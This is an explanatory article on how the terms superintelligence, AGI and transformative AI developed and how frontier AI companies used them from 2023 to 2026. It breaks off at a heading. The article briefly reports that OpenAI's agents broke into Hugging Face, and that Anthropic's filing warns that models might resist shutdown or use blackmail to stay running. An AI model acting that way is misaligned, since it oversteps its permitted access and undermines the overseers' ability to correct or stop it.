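# The return of superintelligence as a declared goal and a declared danger in AI debate, 2023–2026

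## Superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI: what each term means

Superintelligence is the usual word for an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word familiar with his 2014 book of that title. Over the next few years, many people who worried about advanced AI switched to other terms, chiefly "transformative AI". The word later returned, and by late 2026 it appeared in company names such as Safe Superintelligence and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in the title of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although the legal meaning stays the same for now, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's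 briefing *What's In A Name* (2026).

"Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" describe what a system can do, while "transformative AI", in its original sense, describes AI's effect on the world. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it has passed a milestone, because one is judging by test results and the other by economic effects.

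### Superintelligence and its three forms

In 2014, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Holden Karnofsky quoted that line in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he proposed a rival term. The definition doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly". "Virtually all" matters more, because it rules out systems that beat people at only a limited set of tasks. That excludes AlphaGo, which could only play Go, though it played far better than nearly everyone and won four of five games against the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016.

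The definitions also differ in which humans they use for comparison. In a 2009 answer for the website Edge, Bostrom wrote of an intelligence that vastly outperforms "the best human brains", whereas the 2014 wording has only "humans". A system can be much better at mathematics than the average person and still worse than the best mathematicians, so the choice affects what counts as superintelligence.

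Bostrom then described three ways in which an intellect could be that far ahead:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (*Collective superintelligence*). That last condition keeps out today's companies, governments and academic fields, which are already collective intelligences of a sort.
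- A quality superintelligence, in the wording of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The comparison is with the gap between people and other animals.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", meaning the kinds of work each suits. A collective, for example, is good at jobs that split into parallel parts and less good where every step depends on the one before. He considered their "indirect reach" the same, because any one form could eventually produce the other two, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on his book. He also gave reasons to expect machines to reach superintelligence before biological brains do: electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and signal to each other about two million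 times faster, and people can copy software at will.

A commenter in that reading group raised an objection to the collective form that still matters to anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive as a very large number of AI agents working together. He had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and found that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that extra minds add almost nothing unless somebody fixes how they are organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations.

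### The intelligence explosion

The idea predates Bostrom. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

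Good opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so one author raised both the hope and the danger from the start.

The argument is weak at the step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". An explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next easier or faster by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, later wrote a long report on this question of returns on reinvested intelligence, and he still classed it as an open problem. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes two critics' doubts. The writer Kevin Kelly thought that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes, and the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

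Three further terms come out of Good's paragraph, and people use them constantly in the later debate.

Recursive self-improvement is the process he described, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. It comes in degrees, and an AI system that writes some of its successor's code is a limited case. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own actions, rather than the work of outsiders, mainly drive its further improvement.

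Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Good's word "docile" covers both alignment and human control, but a system can be badly aligned and still be under control. As long as its developers can switch it off, it is a defective product. The worry about superintelligence is largely that a system much more capable than its overseers might be able to stop them from switching it off.

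### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition, but it roughly means an AI system that matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In 2016, Karnofsky used Wikipedia's definition, a machine that could "successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Taken literally, that is a very high bar, since no individual can do every intellectual task that some person can. He also gave a looser, related term from expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence", which only requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

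Machine abilities are uneven, so popular accounts that arrange these terms as a ladder are useful but a bit misleading. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for example, puts single-task systems at the bottom, human-equivalent AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. But a system that had just reached human level at its weakest task would probably be far above it at many others. Karnofsky made nearly this point about any AI broad enough to do most jobs. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence narrow the gap between AGI and superintelligence further, because if AGI existed as software, its owners could run it faster and in many copies, and that might be enough for superintelligence without any new ideas.

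The terms also overlap in proposed legislation. The bill from Sanders and Casar applies the term "Artificial Superintelligence" to any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most people would call a system that only matches human capabilities AGI.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's alternative, transformative AI, is defined by its consequences. He was then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a major priority, and he wanted a category based on how much a development would matter. He roughly defined AI as transformative if it sets off a change in civilisation "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution, the most significant developments in history he could think of.

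Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a detailed version. An AI development counts if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

1. AI systems able to fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
2. AI systems able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both.
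3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

He wanted the term to be more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "AGI" for two reasons. First, AI that transformed the world through a few domains might carry different benefits and risks from those of superintelligence, and those would deserve attention too. Second, he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and this view depended on there being many ways to develop it, not all of which require reproducing most of what a human brain does. Defining transformative AI by its consequences also let him set aside whether machines could have consciousness or emotions.

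The detailed version is oddly inconsistent about impact, which matters for the later history of the term. Its first description combines an ability with a judgment about historical impact, the second covers only what AI systems can do and at what cost, whether or not anyone uses them, and the third is about impact alone. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

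### Capability milestones and impact milestones

A capability-defined milestone is a threshold for what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it. An impact-defined milestone is a threshold for AI's observable effects outside the laboratory, such as changes in growth, profit or jobs. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

Suppose a company builds a system that reads the literature on materials, proposes new compounds and designs the experiments to test them, but can't write a contract or plan a holiday. Over twenty years, the compounds it finds make energy and manufacturing so cheap that the economy changes as much as it did in the industrial revolution. The system is clearly transformative in the rough sense, but it is neither AGI nor superintelligent, because its abilities cover only a small part of human thought. Karnofsky gave similar examples, and nuclear weapons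 are a precedent of a kind, since they changed war and international relations without being a technology of general use. But nobody could have announced the milestone on the day the company switched the system on, because the transition had to happen first and people then had to agree on what caused it.

Suppose a developer builds a superintelligent system and secretly keeps it on sealed machines, where it beats the best human experts at everything the developer tests. The developer has reached the capability milestone, but the system has not reached the impact milestone because no one has lost a job and no economic statistic has changed. If the developer then deletes the system, the impact milestone may never be reached.

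| Term | Narrow materials system that remade the economy | Superintelligent system in a sealed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Yes |
| AGI | No | Yes |
| Transformative AI, rough definition (Karnofsky) | Yes | Not yet |
| Transformative AI, detailed definition (Karnofsky) | Only if it could do all of the scientists' work unaided | Yes, if it costs no more to run than human workers |

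A third reading of "transformative" falls between the two columns. In a footnote to *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser explained that his organisation did not necessarily expect the full impact within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" that impact. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose effects may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come. On this reading, the sealed system might already count as transformative, depending on whether anyone could still prevent its impact. The amendment is sensible, but it gives up the main practical advantage of an impact milestone, which is that people can observe whether it has been reached.

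Whether a capability milestone or an impact milestone is more useful depends on the concern. Someone planning for mass unemployment needs to know about impact, and capability is a poor guide to when it will come. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that technologies such as electricity tend to raise productivity only after people have made many complementary inventions. For someone worried about loss of control, growth figures could give warning too late, because the dangerous moment could come in the sealed laboratory, before there is any impact to measure.

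### How transformative AI became a working term, 2016–2022

From the start, the funder Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" to define the scope of its AI grantmaking. This probably helped the term spread among the people it funded, though nobody appears to have measured the effect. Academics also adopted it. The revised version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's paper lists users from 2018 to 2021, including the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone preferred the term to "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same reason as Karnofsky, that AI could have very large effects on society without human-level cognition. They also complained that authors were often vague about what counted as transformative.

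Writers have used "transformative AI" in different senses. Dafoe used it for advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Horowitz used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, a definition based on capability that leaves out impact. The term became common in only parts of the literature, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves described "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the widely used terms.

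Forecasting did the most to establish the term "transformative AI". In 2016 there was no direct evidence about when transformative AI might arrive, so Karnofsky relied partly on the judgment of a few technical advisers and partly on a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, whose respondents had given dates for high-level machine intelligence. The median date for a 10% chance of reaching it was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky argued that these dates were informative because the survey's milestone was mostly harder to reach than transformative AI. He also had major reservations about them, above all that most respondents had probably answered without much thought.

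Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody would be able to afford it. She based the first estimate on several biological quantities, ranging from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the far larger amount that evolution performed in producing brains, and spread her probability across them. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would need less of it and how much developers would be willing to spend, and used these projections to calculate a probability for each year. The report became the standard reference point for people in the field who argued about AI timelines, and "TAI" became their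 usual abbreviation for transformative AI.

Cotra kept the industrial revolution as the benchmark for "transformative" AI. But more computation can make a system more capable without ensuring adoption or economic growth, so the model had to estimate what a trained system would be able to do. Karnofsky's survey evidence also concerned capability. Even while "transformative AI" was the preferred term, the forecasts behind it were based on capability, and the impact was a further assumption.

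## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on superintelligence as a goal

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use different terms for what they are trying to build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states its mission in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its leaders have also written about superintelligence since 2023. Anthropic, which makes Claude, prefers "powerful AI". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reserves "superintelligence" for the top level of a scale it has published, and the dates it predicts are mostly for AGI.

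Of the three companies, OpenAI changed its use of the word "superintelligence" the most. In 2023 it treated superintelligence first as a hazard that needed international inspectors and then as a research problem with a deadline. By June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was using the word to describe the company's business. In late 2026 he was asking for limits on how far superintelligence should go.

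### An inspector and a four-year deadline, 2023

In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* by three of its founders, Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). They described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

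The founders mainly proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". The authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. They wanted to exempt projects below the threshold from licences and audits, and they considered the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also suggested that governments could set up a project for the leading developers to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier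 capability grew each year.

These proposals committed OpenAI to little. The founders wrote that companies "could" voluntarily adopt parts of the regime as a first step, without promising that OpenAI would. Their firmest commitment was to experiment with ways for the public to help set the bounds on AI systems. They gave two reasons for building the technology. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they believed that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs were falling, more developers were joining in and a ban would need something like global surveillance. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* presented the post as a reminder that superintelligence was OpenAI's real goal. That seems fair, since the founders took it for granted that they would help build it, although the post is almost entirely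 about controls.

Six weeks later, OpenAI started a research programme on one item from that post, the unsolved technical problem of making a superintelligence safe. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced a new team that they would lead together. They warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and wrote that it could arrive "this decade". In a footnote, they explained that they chose the word over AGI to stress a much higher level of capability, and that they aimed at the harder target because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop.

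The technical problem was one of supervision. Developers were aligning their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use very large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. They needed some way of trusting that first researcher, so they proposed to:

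- use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how models carry over what they have learned to tasks that nobody can supervise;
- search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that their methods caught them.

*Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) contains the most specific promises of any OpenAI text on superintelligence. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years and aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in that time. On a podcast later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the end date as mid-2027. OpenAI's standard for success was evidence good enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

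OpenAI's compute pledge was narrower than people often remember. It covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. It also applied to work on aligning superintelligence as a whole, with the new team as the "chief basic research bet". Even on this reading, OpenAI seems to have fallen well short. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got the compute. By then Sutskever and Leike had both left, in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* reported the disbanding, drawing on a TechCrunch account that linked the departures to the missing resources. Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence.

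### Altman's essays, 2024–2025

Altman's next notable use of the word was on his personal blog, four months after the team's end. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, argued that deep learning, predictable returns to scale and enormous resources had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, and that cheap computing could spread the resulting prosperity widely. He wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", a line that drew attention and that Morris (2024) put in the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. If "a few" means two or three, the date falls between early 2030 and late 2032. The essay doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it matters because it presents superintelligence chiefly as a source of abundance, whereas sixteen months earlier Altman had presented it as something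 to inspect.

In *Reflections*, a post from the first days of January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The company was therefore "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense". He expected superintelligent tools to speed up science far beyond what people could manage on their own, and he admitted that this sounded like science fiction. The post doesn't define superintelligence or give a date for it. But in it OpenAI's chief executive publicly moved the company's target from AGI to superintelligence, which the 2023 texts never quite did.

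OpenAI made this declaration before it had results to support it. Within two weeks, rumours spread that the company was close to a breakthrough, and Altman told his followers to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). His February essay on the economics of AI, *Three Observations*, discusses AGI throughout but never mentions superintelligence.

In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and said of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". Researchers were already using AI tools to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement because people were still doing the research and the systems weren't rewriting their own code.

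In July 2023 OpenAI gave the alignment problem a team, a budget and a deadline. Two years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested that the best path "might be something like" solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. He did not mention a team, budget or deadline for the alignment work.

As the word moved to the centre, OpenAI became more willing to call superintelligence its business, but the dates its leaders gave don't show that it had come to look much closer. In May 2023 the founders were thinking about the next ten years, so up to 2033. Superalignment's "this decade" ends in 2030, and "a few thousand days" lands in the early 2030s. In October 2025 OpenAI's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still called it only possible that deep learning systems were "less than a decade away from superintelligence",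 according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, a digest of a TechCrunch report. His outer limit was later than the one the founders had given two years before, but all of these estimates are too hedged and imprecise to show a delay.

### OpenAI's 2026 posts

OpenAI first gave a demanding definition of superintelligence in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper of April 2026. According to The Decoder, the paper defined it as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. This addresses a gap in older definitions, which compare the machine with an unaided person. It also means the standard rises as AI tools improve, because the people in the comparison have better help. OpenAI described the transition to superintelligence as already under way, because the best systems had gone from tasks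 that take people minutes to tasks that take hours. Goldman (2026) wrote that the company wanted a public debate about everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. The article's headline also included critics' charge that the proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

In October 2025 OpenAI also announced a nearer, measurable goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. It soon softened the second target. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote of people and machines working together and called for an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

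OpenAI published a progress report, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. The company said that by its own measurements it had reached the first target, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Across the research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays of work for every workday of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also conceded that its measures were preliminary and that the amount of code its researchers wrote was easy to count but hard to interpret.

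That post is about recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, but it uses the terms AGI and "RSI" and never "superintelligence". It committed OpenAI to more than any of Altman's essays did. OpenAI promised to keep publishing its progress towards RSI, whether or not the law required it, and to slow or stop the development of systems that it couldn't adequately safeguard. It had already paused part of its training recently, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It also admitted that it hadn't yet worked out a safe route to full RSI with aligned systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published his own post at the same time, in which he hoped that AI companies would slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

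Altman was still enthusiastic at first after the Hugging Face incident. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the coming transformation "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". By early November, he was writing on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

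He and Brockman made this company policy on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises two principles that follow. The first is that, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, developers should keep superintelligence within a limit relative to people, which can rise over time. The second is that before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what their models are doing.

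OpenAI proposed setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. It decided to publish its own figures despite their commercial value. Perplexity is easy to measure and useful for comparing successive models, but it is less obviously suited to the first principle, because a perplexity score does not show how a model compares with the cleverest human. A limit "relative to people" would need a second measure that links the score to human ability. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

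In the same statement, OpenAI made its strongest commitment on superintelligence, saying the company would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. In 2023 the founders had argued that stopping its development was close to impossible. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised an OpenAI post on keeping the future in human hands but doubted that the company, or anyone else, knew how to do it. He argued that once a superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to hand decisions over to it, and that avoiding a handover requires more than refusing to plan for one.

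### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he thought imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work on its own on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2025 he was more confident than ever that such capabilities were two to three years away.

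Amodei's term "powerful AI" sounds more modest than what it describes. Millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and many times faster, would probably count as both a speed superintelligence and a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Amodei and Altman therefore disagree less about what is coming than their terms suggest. But it would be easier to check whether "powerful AI" had arrived, because Amodei lists its abilities, whereas Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025 don't define superintelligence.

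In autumn 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies are legally liable for what they tell investors in a prospectus, which makes it a useful check on what executives write in essays. Anthropic also wrote that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. On recursive self-improvement, the company cautioned that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

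Readers disagreed about how seriously to take the risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that a draft gave about 80 pages to risk factors and 48 to the business. Yet long risk sections are normal, and companies write them partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits, so the page count is weak evidence that Anthropic believes the warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the published filing in detail and concluded that it played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as routine engineering. He also identified "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and said Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic is telling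 investors that it depends on the process I. J. Good described, without making superintelligence its slogan.

In an amended version of the filing in November, Anthropic went further and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a line that thezvi called highly scary for a company to put before investors. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Like the impact-defined milestones of the previous decade, this one concerns an effect of AI, but the effect is on AI research itself and would show up inside laboratories well before it reached national statistics.

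Anthropic also used the older language of impact, arguing in the draft that AI could reshape the global economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. A change that large would meet Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI. Anthropic avoids the word "superintelligence" more consistently than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and of the three it seems to have stayed closest to the idea of "transformative AI".

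### Google DeepMind's scale

In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, among them the company's co-founder Shane Legg, published *Levels of AGI*. They wanted to replace the single question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis is generality, split into narrow systems built for a particular task and general ones that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The other is performance, which they measured against people:

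- Level 1, emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately, so a narrow system can reach the top level, Level 5. They put the protein-folding program AlphaFold and the game-playing program AlphaZero there. They rated ChatGPT as a general system at Level 1, which they call "emerging AGI". They use "artificial superintelligence" only for a general system at Level 5.

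The scale requires a system to beat every human, which Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't spell out, but it doesn't require a large margin. A system that narrowly beat the best person at each task would qualify, even though it wouldn't "greatly exceed" anyone, as Bostrom's definition requires. Morris and colleagues based the levels on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because deployment depends on legal and social obstacles unrelated to its ability.

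Superintelligence is a category on this scale, but DeepMind's leaders have mostly talked about the levels below it. Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, shortened his estimate for AGI from as soon as ten years to probably three to five years. In a paper on AGI safety in April 2025, the company's researchers concentrated on Level 4, which they considered plausible by 2030. They also assumed that nothing fundamental would stop progress at human level. So DeepMind, like OpenAI, expects AI to surpass human ability, but it hasn't built its public identity around that prospect.

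### Did executives tone the word down in 2025?

In a contrary account of this period, talk of superintelligence peaked in 2024 and then receded. Glenn Lockwood, who works in high-performance computing and keeps public notes on AI, wrote that as of 2025 "all the rhetoric around achieving superintelligence has scaled back significantly". As evidence he cited Altman, who that year called AGI "not a super-useful term".

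The quotation is about AGI, though, and most of the dated texts suggest the opposite about superintelligence. In 2025, Altman named it as OpenAI's aim in January and as its line of research in June, and in October Pachocki estimated when it would arrive. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) returned to the danger in November. It warned that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and recommended shared standards between laboratories and public oversight, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025). Altman's impatience with "AGI" fits this record quite well, since in February he already considered it "a weakly defined term" and had just announced an aim beyond it. He also had to assure readers in a footnote to his February essay that he wasn't reinterpreting OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a complication that "superintelligence" didn't create.

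Lockwood's reading is partly right. Neither *Three Observations* nor *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman's September 2025 post on building data centres, uses the word "superintelligence". OpenAI's leaders kept using the word elsewhere, but they made the event sound calmer. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and it presents the transition as a smooth curve that will feel manageable to live through.

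Lockwood writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected "superintelligence" as early as 2026, but Amodei's essay used that date for "powerful AI". Such paraphrases may have made the word seem more common among executives than it was, which is a good reason to rely on the companies' own texts.

| Company | Date | Term used | Definition given | Timescale given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Superintelligence | Dramatically more capable than AGI | Conceivable within ten years |
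| OpenAI | July 2023 | Superintelligence | Much smarter than humans | Could arrive this decade |
| OpenAI (Altman) | September 2024 | Superintelligence | None | Possibly "a few thousand days" |
| OpenAI (Altman) | January 2025 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| OpenAI (Altman) | June 2025 | Digital superintelligence | None | "Close" |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | Superintelligence | Outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI help | Transition already under way |
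| OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI; RSI; automated AI researcher | A researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | March 2028 for the researcher |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | October 2024 | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | As early as 2026 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI | Set in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Perhaps "imminently" |
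| Google DeepMind | November 2023 | Artificial superintelligence (Level 5, general) | Better than every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks | None |

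## Companies and teams named for superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence Inc. launched in June 2024, followed by Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025. Safe Superintelligence promises a "safe" superintelligence, Meta a "personal" one and Microsoft a "humanist" one. None of their founding texts includes a test an outsider could use to determine when the organisation had succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written about superintelligence or something close to it, but do not use the word in their names.

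### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, a former partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI engineer, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024).

The founding text of Safe Superintelligence is just over 200 words long. The founders declare superintelligence "within reach" and promise "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They say this focus will keep product cycles from distracting them, and that their business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. They plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

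Nobody outside the company could check that promise, because the founders don't define superintelligence or safety, or explain how they would measure whether one was ahead of the other. A year earlier, Sutskever's Superalignment plan at OpenAI had at least included a deadline, a share of computing power and a standard of evidence.

Investors didn't seem to mind that SSI had no revenue and nothing to sell. It raised $1 billion within four months of its founding and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, then invested $5 billion. That brought the total to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, which cites The Economist. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) had put the total at $7 billion in August. SSI also got access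 to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July.

SSI is an extreme example of a wider trend of well-funded research companies with few products. Singh reports that 29 such "neolabs" raised a combined $23 billion over two years and that fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. A non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also uses the word "superintelligence" in its name. It is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before a system goes into use.

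For two years SSI published no research, and its website had little beyond a mission statement and a recruitment notice, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The best public guide to its thinking was Sutskever's long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he thought AI was now returning to research. He said that more data and computing power would still bring progress, but that today's models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations.

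In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, then wrote that he had been given access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model, and a16z is an investor in SSI, so his post was weak evidence for Baker's claim. Releasing an ordinary language model would be hard to reconcile with SSI's promise of a single product, unless the company claimed that the model was already a superintelligence.

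### Meta Superintelligence Labs

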